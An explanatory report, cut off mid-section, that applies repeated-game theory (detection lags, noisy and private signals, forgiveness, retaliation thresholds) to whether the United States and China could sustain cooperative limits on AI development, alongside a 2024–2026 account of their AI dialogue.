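# Observability of defection and the limits of repeated-game cooperation in AI development

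## Reciprocity between rivals, and what defection in AI would be

Repeated-game theory is the mathematical study of how parties choose when they face each other more than once and each one's outcome depends on what the others do. It offers an explanation of how rivals can keep a bargain without a court or police force to enforce it, in which each side complies today because it expects the other to respond to a breach tomorrow. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union rested partly on that logic and partly on satellites that could photograph missile silos, because a state can respond to a breach only if it notices it.

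This condition is hard to meet in artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China lead the field, and each fears the other's progress. Developers train their models inside guarded buildings, and improvements in method leave little outward trace. Whether the threat of retaliation could hold the two countries to a limit depends first on what would count as breaking it, and then on how soon each would learn that the other had done so.

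### The prisoner's dilemma and the effect of repetition

The usual starting point for studying reciprocity is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the most familiar version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

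| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in either case, and B can reason the same way, so they end with 1 point each when both could have had 3. Talking beforehand does not help, because a promise does not change the payoffs. In AI development, 5 would be the payoff for racing ahead while a rival holds back, and 0 the payoff for holding back while the rival races. Whether the real payoffs follow this order is open to dispute. A government that expected an uncontrolled race to end in disaster for everyone, including the winner, would not rank defecting alone as the best outcome.

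If the same two players will meet again, a player who defects now can be worse off later. But when both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Cooperating in the round before it then can't secure cooperation in the last, so neither has a reason to cooperate there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Under strict reasoning, players will cooperate in this game only if they don't know when it will end.

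Game theorists express the weight of later rounds with the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1. A player multiplies the value of a point by δ for each round the player has to wait for it. At δ = 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81. The factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the game will stop before the next round. The political scientist Robert Axelrod gave the idea its popular name, the shadow of the future.

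How large δ must be to sustain cooperation depends on the threatened punishment. A player using the strategy called grim trigger cooperates until it sees one defection and never cooperates again. Against such an opponent, steady cooperation earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A defector earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worth at least as much as defection when δ is 1/2 or more. When δ is 0.9, cooperation earns 30 points and defection earns 14. When δ is 0.4, cooperation earns 5 and defection earns about 5.7, so the threat does not deter defection.

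Tit-for-tat is milder, but it also deters less. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move, so a single defection draws a single punishment if the defector then returns to cooperating. That defector gets 5 and 0 over two rounds in which it could have had 3 and 3. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting once only if 3 + 3δ is at least 5, which puts the threshold at 2/3. Meeting either threshold makes lasting cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Defection by both players in every round is also an equilibrium, because neither gains by cooperating alone.

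A side that expects to win a rivalry outright expects few later rounds. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw "a winner-takes-all race". Anyone who believes that has a low δ, however patient they are, because the winner would no longer need the loser's cooperation. Even perfect detection of defection would not sustain a bargain between two such players.

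### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, Axelrod, then at the University of Michigan, invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. He received fourteen entries for the first tournament and added a program that moved at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself. Tit-for-tat, written by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the shortest program and had the highest average score. Axelrod described the results in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984).

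Axelrod published his analysis and invited a second set of entries. He received 62 programs from people who knew what had won and why, and some had built theirs to exploit it. This time each match ended at a random point, so nobody could plan for the last round. Tit-for-tat won again. Programs that never defected first took the top eight places in the first tournament and all but one of the top fifteen in the second.

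The results are narrower than their fame suggests. Tit-for-tat never outscored its opponent in a direct match, and it cannot, because it defects only after the other player has. It won on total points by settling into long runs of mutual cooperation, worth 3 points a round, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. The ranking also depended on which programs entered. Axelrod calculated that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. Someone entered it in the second, where it finished 24th. When future payoffs matter enough, no strategy is best against all possible opponents. The programs also remained equals throughout. None could use its points to cripple an opponent or leave the game, which is what governments fear a rival could do with a lead in AI.

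The most important feature of the design for this report is that, after every round, each program immediately received an accurate record of which of two possible moves the other had made. Governments have no such record. A government can copy only the last move it has observed, and if that observation is late or wrong, reciprocity may fail to deter a cheat or may punish a side that kept its word.

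### What would count as defection

In the tournaments, "defect" was one of two available moves, but the term has to be defined before it can be applied to Washington and Beijing. A workable definition of defection is breaking an agreed or tacit limit on AI development that the other side relies on. Even a hostile, secret and damaging act is not a defection unless the other side had held back because it expected the act not to happen.

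Defection from an agreed limit is easier to identify than defection from tacit restraint, because conduct can be compared with a text or at least an announcement. Axelrod's historical example of tacit restraint was the Western Front in the First World War, where British and German units on quiet stretches of the line held their fire for weeks without negotiating a truce. A sudden barrage broke an understanding that both sides recognised. However, the soldiers lived within earshot of each other and knew that the enemy could shoot and was choosing not to.

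It is hard to know whether a rival in AI is holding back by choice, as the argument over China's intentions shows. Many American developers are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a model able to do any intellectual task a person can. Scott Kennedy, a specialist on the Chinese economy, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing concentrates on spreading AI through manufacturing and the rest of the economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Joe Biden, doubted that China had chosen to be behind the United States, and pointed to Chinese laboratories' complaints that they lack computing power. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said some Americans suspect that the talk of applications hides a secret AGI programme, although the newspaper reported that most insiders take Beijing's stated direction as genuine. China's outward behaviour could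 therefore come from choice, incapacity or concealment, and China has restraint to abandon later only if it is a choice.

Most of what the United States and China do to each other over AI is ordinary competition. The US government decides which Nvidia chips Chinese firms may buy. In April 2026, the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training other models on their outputs to reproduce their performance. These acts may be harmful, and some may be unlawful, but they are not defections, because neither government had agreed with the other to refrain from them.

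If the two countries one day agreed to limit AI development, the simplest limit to write down would be a cap on training compute, the amount of calculation used to produce a model, because engineers can count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act already uses such a figure, presuming that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act imposes duties above that threshold but does not forbid exceeding it. Under a treaty cap, any training run over the limit would be a defection. The drafters would still have to decide whether two runs count as one when the second continues from the first, and whether calculation spent on improving a finished model adds to the total.

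A cap on capability targets what governments fear more directly. The parties might promise, for example, not to build a model that can break into well-defended networks without human help. But developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training, so a laboratory could cross the line without meaning to. The prisoner's dilemma does not cover this case, because its players choose their moves.

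A limit on automated AI research would restrict the use of AI systems to design and train their successors. A common American view is that this process would let the first country to reach AGI leave all others behind. The limit would be difficult to define because programmers in both countries already work with AI tools, so the rule would have to specify how much of the work people must direct. A breach would be a working practice inside a laboratory.

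Finally, limits on deployment apply to what people do with a finished model, such as releasing it to the public or connecting it to weapons, but do not restrict development. A state could comply fully while building its strongest systems and break the limit only when it wanted to use them.

### What the two governments have agreed

Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and authorised talks. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first dialogue on AI between the two governments. Each side issued a readout, but Geopolitechs, in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, found no major substantive agreement in the public record. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls,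 the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The participants the newspaper names are American, and a Chinese account might differ.

Even so, the episode shows how rivals can disagree about what counts as defection. Washington came to discuss loss of control, while Beijing wanted to discuss chip controls, which it saw as an attempt to hold China back. Two governments that disagree about which acts are part of the game will also disagree about who defected first, so each can describe its own defection as a response to the other's.

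In Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the two governments' clearest joint commitment on AI. It covers only how AI is used, so either country could train a model of any size without violating it, and it includes no procedure for verifying compliance.

Official dialogue then lapsed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, written at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the gap of more than two years remarkable given the pace of the technology. Sullivan said he had urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found little interest. The Los Angeles Times reported that Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, changed minds because its ability to penetrate computer systems alarmed officials in both capitals. President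 Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and on 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced on the government's website, gov.cn, that the two leaders had agreed to open a dialogue on AI.

The dialogue took shape in September as part of the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports China's Ministry of Commerce as saying that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead it and had already held a first session. Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American text, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it together with the Chinese one. The two passages are nearly identical, though the White House writes "super intelligence"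 or "SI", Trump's preferred name for AI, and puts the next exchange "by" November where the Chinese State Council puts it "in" November. Both set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents, but neither contains any limits.

Trump had ruled one out before the summit. He wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi spoke of always keeping AI development under human control, which is compatible with Trump's position and many others.

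The incident channel is the most concrete result of the visit, but much of it has yet to be designed. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each country would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Triolo gave the example of an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in either country as a likely trigger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. The channel might in time carry information that helps detect a breach, but its stated purpose is to warn of accidents and attacks.

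Bessent gave the fullest American description of the project on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Exchanging testing methods does not oblige anyone to test, or to withhold a model that does badly. Bessent described the channel as something the two countries "are establishing" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert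 Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as cited in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

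American officials made the larger claims after the delegation had flown home. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. On the same day, Trump announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". He did not say what these would restrict, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted. None of the three reports mentions a separate November session of the dialogue.

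### Whether any limit on development exists

As of late November 2026, the public record contains no limit on AI development that either government could break. The two have not agreed to cap training compute or capability, or to restrict automated research. On deployment, they have the 2024 nuclear statement and Bessent's oral report of a wider understanding on military force. A breach of either would occur inside a chain of command and would not show how fast a country was building new models. A government could also fail to send a warning through the incident channel, but until the two agree on a threshold for warnings, neither can show that the other owed it one.

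Tacit restraint is harder to rule out because nobody signs it. Public statements give little evidence of it, since a rival cannot rely on restraint from a government that announces its intention to stay ahead. VOA quotes Trump as saying at the APEC summit that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Bessent insisted that the military understanding was separate from competition, but he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

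If either country were now secretly carrying out the largest training run in history, it would therefore be competing, not defecting. The joint guardrails could change that if they included a cap on development, but Trump's phrase is vague enough that it could also mean another statement about weapons. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

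## How late or mistaken detection weakens reciprocity

Suppose that Washington and Beijing agreed on a cap and one of them secretly broke it. The arithmetic of grim trigger and tit-for-tat extends to breaches that the other side discovers late, by luck or never, and to false alarms, in which a government sees a breach that did not happen. Axelrod's payoffs are T = 5 for defecting alone (the temptation), R = 3 for mutual cooperation (the reward), P = 1 for mutual defection (the punishment) and S = 0 for cooperating alone (the sucker's payoff).

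### Discovery after a fixed lag

Let two players use grim trigger, and let a defection stay hidden for L rounds, counting the round in which it begins. The cheat collects T in each of those rounds and P in every round after them, which adds up to

T(1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)) + P(δ^L + δ^(L+1) + …) = (T − (T − P)δ^L) / (1 − δ).

Steady cooperation, worth R/(1 − δ), is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T − (T − P)δ^L, which rearranges to

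δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. When L is 1, this is the standard threshold for grim trigger. At δ = 0.9, the condition holds for lags of up to six rounds, since 0.9^6 is 0.53. At δ = 0.8, it holds for lags of only up to three.

With these payoffs, the longest tolerable detection lag is the delay at which a player values a future gain half as much as the same gain today. A government that halves the value of a gain two years away will not profit from cheating that its rival discovers within two years. If it halves the value of a gain only six months away, its rival must discover the cheating within six months. This result depends on the payoffs but not on the length of a round. Increasing the temptation payoff from 5 to 9 raises the bound from 0.5 to 0.75 and cuts the tolerable lag at δ = 0.9 from six rounds to two.

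The repeated prisoner's dilemma also has the same payoffs in every round, so it probably understates the harm from late discovery in AI. A developer that secretly trains a model for a year still has the model after being discovered. One simple way to represent this lead is to raise the payoff the cheat receives once punishment begins. If that payoff is 2 instead of 1, the bound becomes two-thirds and the tolerable lag at δ = 0.9 is three rounds. If it is 3, the cheat does as well under punishment as under cooperation, so even instant discovery does not deter cheating.

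A lag in detection can also hide restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms racing towards a possible disaster and find that racing forever can become self-enforcing when firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped.

A third player who sees a defection immediately can limit the harm that delayed detection does to cooperation. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009) analyzes a three-player dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 in the first round, 2 while only one of the others is punishing, and 1 once both are. If everyone observes moves immediately, cooperation requires a discount factor δ, which measures the players' patience, of at least one-third. If two of the players see each other's moves a round late, they need 0.414. The requirement never exceeds one-half, however long their delay, because the player who sees the defection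 immediately starts the punishment. Two governments with no third player need a δ that approaches 1 as the delay grows.

### Discovery by chance

Intelligence services don't work to a timetable, so it may be more realistic to give each round of cheating a chance p of discovery. A cheat who defects until the other side notices has an expected payoff V that satisfies

V = T + δ[pP/(1 − δ) + (1 − p)V].

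The cheat gets T now. In the next round it either faces permanent punishment or is back where it started. Solving for V and requiring that R/(1 − δ) be at least as large gives

p ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P)).

With Axelrod's payoffs, the required chance of detection per round is (1 − δ)/δ, which is 0.11 at δ = 0.9 and 0.25 at δ = 0.8. Monitoring that misses eight in nine breaches can therefore still deter a patient player, because a player who keeps cheating runs the same risk every round and, once caught, loses the gains from future cooperation.

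A 0.11 chance of discovery per round can still deter cheating, even though discovery then takes nine rounds on average and a fixed lag of seven rounds was already too long. Because later payoffs are discounted, discovery in the first few rounds hurts the cheat a great deal, while the extra gains from a long escape count for little. Unpredictable discovery therefore deters better than discovery after a known, fixed delay equal to the average.

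The low figure assumes that detection in each round is independent of earlier rounds. That is a strong assumption for secret facilities, because a hiding place that has worked for a year will probably work for another. In the extreme case, a method of concealment either fails in its first round or succeeds forever. The condition becomes p ≥ (T − R)/(δ(T − P)), and at δ = 0.9 the required chance of detection rises from 0.11 to 0.56.

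Tit-for-tat requires far faster and more reliable detection, because its single punishment takes only R − S, or 3 points, from the defector, and a missed defection goes unpunished. Defecting gains 2 points, so deterring it requires a lag L short enough that δ^L ≥ 2/3. Without a lag, the chance of detection must be at least 2/(3δ).

| δ | Longest lag, grim trigger | Longest lag, tit-for-tat | Lowest detection chance per round, grim trigger | Lowest detection chance per round, tit-for-tat |
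|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 rounds | 1 round | 25% | 83% |
| 0.90 | 6 rounds | 3 rounds | 11% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 13 rounds | 7 rounds | 5% | 70% |
| 0.99 | 68 rounds | 40 rounds | 1% | 67% |

Grim trigger looks like a much better choice on these figures for a government with poor intelligence, but the figures assume that nobody ever sees a breach that did not happen. Under grim trigger, one such mistake ends cooperation permanently.

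### How errors turn into feuds

Under tit-for-tat, a single mistake damages cooperation but doesn't end it. Suppose both sides are complying and Washington wrongly concludes that Beijing has defected. Washington defects in the next round while Beijing cooperates. In the round after that, each copies the other's last move, so Beijing defects and Washington cooperates. They continue to take turns defecting, and each alternates between payoffs of 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 per round.

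Only another error can break the pattern. If one player cooperates when it should have retaliated, both cooperate again. If one defects when it should have cooperated, both defect, and they go on defecting until a further error restores the alternation. When errors are rare and equally likely for both players, any error that occurs during mutual cooperation or mutual defection leads to alternation, while an error during alternation leads to either of the others with equal chance. Over the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter defecting. The average payoff is

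(1/4 × 3) + (1/2 × 2.5) + (1/4 × 1) = 2.25.

When errors occur, two tit-for-tat players eventually do no better on average than two players who toss a coin in every round. Rarer errors delay this decline but don't change the long-run result, which is why Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor examined the same weakness in a 1987 article on reciprocity in an uncertain world, where players can mistake accidents for deliberate defection.

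However, 2.25 is a long-run average, and governments may not play for long enough to reach it. If each player errs once in a hundred rounds, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average. Two players who begin by cooperating and have a discount factor of 0.9 still average about 2.9 points per round. Noise is a serious threat to tit-for-tat when errors are frequent or the relationship is long, and a modest one otherwise.

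### What forgiveness repairs and what it gives away

The simplest fix is generous tit-for-tat, which cooperates after a randomly chosen fraction g of the defections it sees. Each defection may therefore go unanswered, which ends the cycle of retaliation. If g is one-third, an error provokes two retaliations on average before both sides cooperate again. If errors are rare, the long-run payoff stays close to 3.

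The forgiveness probability g must be low enough that a deliberate cheat can't profit from it. Against a generous opponent, a player who always defects gets 5 points when the opponent forgives and 1 when it does not, for an average of 1 + 4g. That is less than the 3 points from cooperating as long as g is below one-half. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation is profitable at lower values of g. The player gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 in the next round with probability 1 − g. For very patient players, this is unprofitable only if 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so they can forgive up to one defection in three. The limit drops to about 26% at δ = 0.9 and about 17% at δ = 0.8.

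Molander concluded that a player can be generous in this way without inviting exploitation. This is true in that cheating brings no more than compliance. But the cheat does better than against strict tit-for-tat, and its victim does worse. Against an opponent that forgives one defection in three, constant cheating yields 2.33 points a round instead of 1, and the victim's average falls from 1 to 0.67. Missed detection adds to the problem. If a government notices half of its rival's breaches and forgives a third of the ones it notices, it answers only one breach in three. To deter cheating at δ = 0.9, it would need to answer about three in four.

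Contrite tit-for-tat repairs errors without letting defections go unpunished, by keeping track of who is in the wrong. A player that defects without provocation loses its good standing and regains it by cooperating while the other side retaliates once. After an accidental defection, the offender gets 5 and then 0, the victim gets 0 and then 5, and both return to cooperation. The offender would have earned 6 from two rounds of mutual cooperation, so a player that defects deliberately and pretends it was an accident ends up worse off. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoners-Dilemma* compared generosity and contrition in tournaments and simulations. Generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, and contrition was even better against players that had.

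Contrition works only if the offender knows that it offended. It can help when a laboratory crosses a limit by accident and finds out afterwards, but not when a false alarm leads one country to retaliate against another that complied. The compliant country sees the retaliation as an unprovoked attack and retaliates in turn, and each government is convinced that it is in good standing. Generosity can end the retaliation because it does not require the two sides to agree on who started it.

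The direction of the error also matters. Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, separated unfavourable noise, which turns cooperation into defection, from favourable noise, which does the reverse. In AI development, the first corresponds to a false alarm and the second to a missed breach. Unfavourable noise set off unsynchronised retaliation or endless defection among strategies quick to retaliate, though generosity and contrition tempered these effects. Favourable noise helped forgiving strategies out of feuds but also exposed them to exploitation. Contrite tit-for-tat was generally among the best performers in Signorino's simulations. However, *Don't Look Back in Anger*, an article on rivals with conflicting accounts of the past, points out that such models usually let players recognise errors afterwards, so that both still agree on the history.

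People in laboratory experiments also tend to be lenient. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had volunteers play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the computer sometimes changed their intended moves. Where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, successful strategies did not retaliate for a first defection. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022) noted that many of the tit-for-tat strategies seen in that experiment were not equilibria, so a player facing them could have gained by doing something else. A government that waited for a second secret training run before retaliating might lose much more than the small sums these volunteers risked.

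### Punishment without guilt

Forgiveness softens the response to a suspicious signal. Players can instead respond to every such signal, but only for a limited time. *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1982; published in *Econometrica* in 1984) developed this approach for cartels. The firms in its model agree to restrict output to keep the price high. They can't see each other's output, only the market price, which falls if someone cheats but also if demand is weak. The firms therefore set a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all produce at the competitive level for a fixed number of periods and then go back to restricting output.

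In equilibrium no firm cheats, but price wars still happen. Every firm can work out that weak demand caused the latest one, yet they fight it because if they excused low prices caused by weak demand, cheating would go unpunished and some firm would start. A government using such a rule would sometimes have to abandon an AI limit while privately believing that its rival had kept to it.

The same reasoning shows what false alarms do to the detection condition. Let q be the chance per round that an alarm sounds when both sides comply, and p the chance when one cheats, and suppose that both sides see each alarm. Under grim trigger, the value W of complying satisfies

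W = R + δ[(1 − q)W + qP/(1 − δ)].

Cheating for one round gains T − R and raises the chance of punishment from q to p. It does not pay if δ(p − q)(W − P/(1 − δ)) is at least T − R. Solving the first equation gives W − P/(1 − δ) = (R − P)/(1 − δ + δq), and with Axelrod's payoffs the condition reduces to

p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + 2q.

Each percentage point of false alarms thus raises the detection rate needed for deterrence by two points. One point arises because compliant players now face some of the risk of punishment meant for cheats. The other arises because cooperation that may end by accident is worth less, so the threat to end it deters less.

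Suppose an alarm sounds in 50% of rounds with cheating and 5% of rounds without. At δ = 0.9, the condition requires it to sound in only 21% of rounds with cheating, so permanent punishment easily deters cheating, but false alarms lower the average payoff from 3 to 2.38. Under Green and Porter's limited punishment, each alarm triggers four rounds of mutual defection, the minimum needed to deter cheating, and the average payoff is 2.73.

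Some loss remains because the cartel's alarm does not identify who cheated, so everyone has to suffer, including the innocent. In 1994 the economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin showed when players can avoid this loss. They proved a folk theorem for imperfect public monitoring, in which everyone sees the same noisy signal. Folk theorems state that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could force on it.

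The signal has to let players statistically distinguish one player's deviations from another's. For each pair of players, the theorem uses a table with one row for each action either player might take while everyone else keeps to the plan. Each row lists the probabilities of the possible signals. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, the table has four rows. The two rows for keeping to the plan are identical, so at most three rows can be linearly independent, and the theorem requires that three are (a condition called pairwise full rank). A market price fails this test when both firms are cooperating, because cheating by either firm would lower the price by the same amount. When players can use the signal to tell the two firms' deviations apart, they can shift future gains from the likely cheat to the likely victim with little waste.

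AI monitoring probably meets that requirement more easily than cartel monitoring does, because a new data centre in Inner Mongolia is not evidence about American compliance. The harder requirement is that the signal be public. The theorem also concerns what is possible as δ approaches 1. It does not establish that two particular governments are patient enough, or that they would settle on the cooperative outcome among the many it allows.

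### Signals that only one side sees

With a public signal, both players know when a punishment has started and when it will end, but intelligence is usually a private signal. If an American agency picks up signs of a forbidden training run, Beijing does not know what the agency saw. If Washington then retaliates and Beijing has complied, Beijing sees only a breach by Washington. Even if Beijing has cheated, it cannot be sure whether Washington is punishing it or defecting for an unrelated reason.

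Private signals also weaken the incentive to punish. Suppose Washington is confident that the threat of retaliation has kept Beijing honest. If it then receives a report of cheating, the report is more likely to be false than true. Retaliating would start a conflict that Beijing does not expect, so Washington does better to ignore the report. But if Washington always ignores such reports, Beijing has no reason to stay honest. Firms in Green and Porter's model avoid this problem because they all see the same public price, and each expects the others to respond to it at the same time.

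Theorists have found two ways around the difficulty. Players can publicly announce what they have seen and act on the announcements, which makes the information common again if each has a reason to report truthfully. Or they can use belief-free strategies, in which each player mixes its moves so that, whatever it has seen, the other does equally well with any available action. Neither player then needs to guess what the other has seen. Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski used this idea in 2006 to prove a folk theorem for private signals that are almost always right.

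Such precise balancing is a lot to ask of a government, and people do not do it in experiments. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2016), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, found that many volunteers with private signals played some form of generous tit-for-tat, but their pattern of retaliation did not match the theoretical equilibrium.

### Waiting for late signals

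Late observation creates private information, since a player may not know whether the other has yet learned of a given move. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011; published 2014) gives the most general treatment. In its solution, players wait to respond. If every signal arrives within K rounds of the move it concerns, they divide the game into K + 1 separate threads. With a maximum delay of two rounds, the first thread is rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second is rounds 2, 5, 8 and so on, and the third is rounds 3, 6, 9 and so on. In round 4, each player responds only to what happened in round 1, which everyone has seen by then.

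Each thread is an ordinary repeated game with no lag and a discount factor of δ^(K+1). Any outcome that patient players could sustain with immediate signals can therefore be sustained with delayed signals if the players are patient enough. For grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma, δ^(K+1) must be at least 0.5. This is the condition derived earlier, because K rounds of delay give the defector K + 1 rounds of temptation payoffs.

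Cooperation is harder to sustain when delays have no fixed maximum or some signals never arrive. The players can still choose a waiting period long enough for nearly all signals to come in. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that two sufficiently patient players can then sustain cooperation if signals are almost perfect when they arrive and the chance that one never arrives is small. For noisier public signals and any number of players, they also assumed that players can communicate immediately and that a player who has not yet received a signal thinks it unlikely that everyone else is still waiting too. If one side will probably never learn anything about the other's actions, the other has no reason to consider future rounds.

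They also assumed that each late signal shows when the reported action took place. But an intelligence report may establish only that a rival trained a large model at some point in the last two years. Neither side could then be certain whether the run predated the agreement, or whether an earlier retaliation had already answered it.

Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce showed in 1991 that delay can help when signals are noisy, because judging several rounds together lets players punish by mistake less often. Suppose again that an alarm sounds in 50% of cheating rounds and 5% of honest ones, with independent errors. A government that acts only after alarms in two successive rounds has a 1 in 400 chance of acting wrongly on any pair of honest rounds, and a 1 in 4 chance of catching a breach that continues through both. But waiting allows another round of hidden lead, and a cheater that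 stops after one round will almost always escape.

### Where to set the threshold for retaliation

Most evidence of cheating is a matter of degree, such as a rival's data centres using more electricity than expected or its chip purchases looking high. George Downs and David Rocke examined this kind of problem for weapons in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), where states with imperfect knowledge of each other's arsenals have to decide how to respond to an apparent build-up. A state that sets a lower threshold for retaliation punishes more cheating but also more innocent variation.

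To see the size of the trade-off, suppose that both governments see a single reading each round. The reading is normally distributed, and cheating raises its mean by one standard deviation. After any reading above the threshold, both governments defect permanently. The discount factor δ is 0.9.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the honest average | False alarms per round | Cheating detected per round | Detection needed to deter | Average payoff when both comply |
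|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 72.8% | threat fails |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 42.8% | 1.82 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 24.5% | 2.25 |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% | 2.66 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 6.7% | 12.4% | threat fails |

The most sensitive threshold detects the most cheating but fails to deter it, because honest players are punished nearly half as often as cheaters. The least sensitive threshold, 2.5, produces hardly any false alarms but misses too much cheating to deter it. The best of the thresholds that work is 2.0, which misses 84% of cheating in any one round.

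With the threshold lowered to 1.0, a shorter punishment of nine rounds is enough to deter defection, but the average payoff is only 2.07. David Pearce explained the general reason in a 1992 passage reproduced in the blog post *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010). Punishing mildly over a wider range of outcomes usually wastes more, because the wider range has a "poorer ability to discriminate between good and bad behavior". In theory, it is therefore better to punish rarely and severely.

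That advice suits cartels better than nuclear powers. It depends on both players knowing exactly how noisy the signal is, and in the example the best threshold satisfies the condition by only a fifth of a percentage point. If cheating raised the reading slightly less than they supposed, the threat would no longer deter it. A government that wanted a margin for error would have to accept more false alarms or obtain better monitoring. It also could not count on experience to correct a threshold set too high. At 2.5, a rival that cheated in every round would have an even chance of going ten rounds without setting off an alarm.

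## The view that AI defection cannot be seen in time

The detection lags calculated so far are based on the assumption that a government can still punish a cheat after learning of the breach. Many who doubt that Washington and Beijing could restrain each other reject that assumption. They argue that AI is a contest one side may win outright, and that the winner would then have nothing to fear from the loser. They also argue that a rival would notice a breach too late or misread what it noticed. The two claims reinforce each other, because a contest that may end soon leaves less time for detection.

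### How a possible end shortens the tolerable lag

Suppose that a round lasts a quarter of a year and that each quarter carries a chance h that one side wins for good. Later rounds then count only if the contest is still open, so a point next quarter is worth δ(1 − h) of a point now instead of δ. The earlier results for grim trigger still hold with this smaller factor in place of δ. With Axelrod's payoffs, a lag of L quarters is tolerable if

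[δ(1 − h)]^L ≥ 0.5.

The table uses δ = 0.95, so a government values a point a year from now at about 0.81 of a point today.

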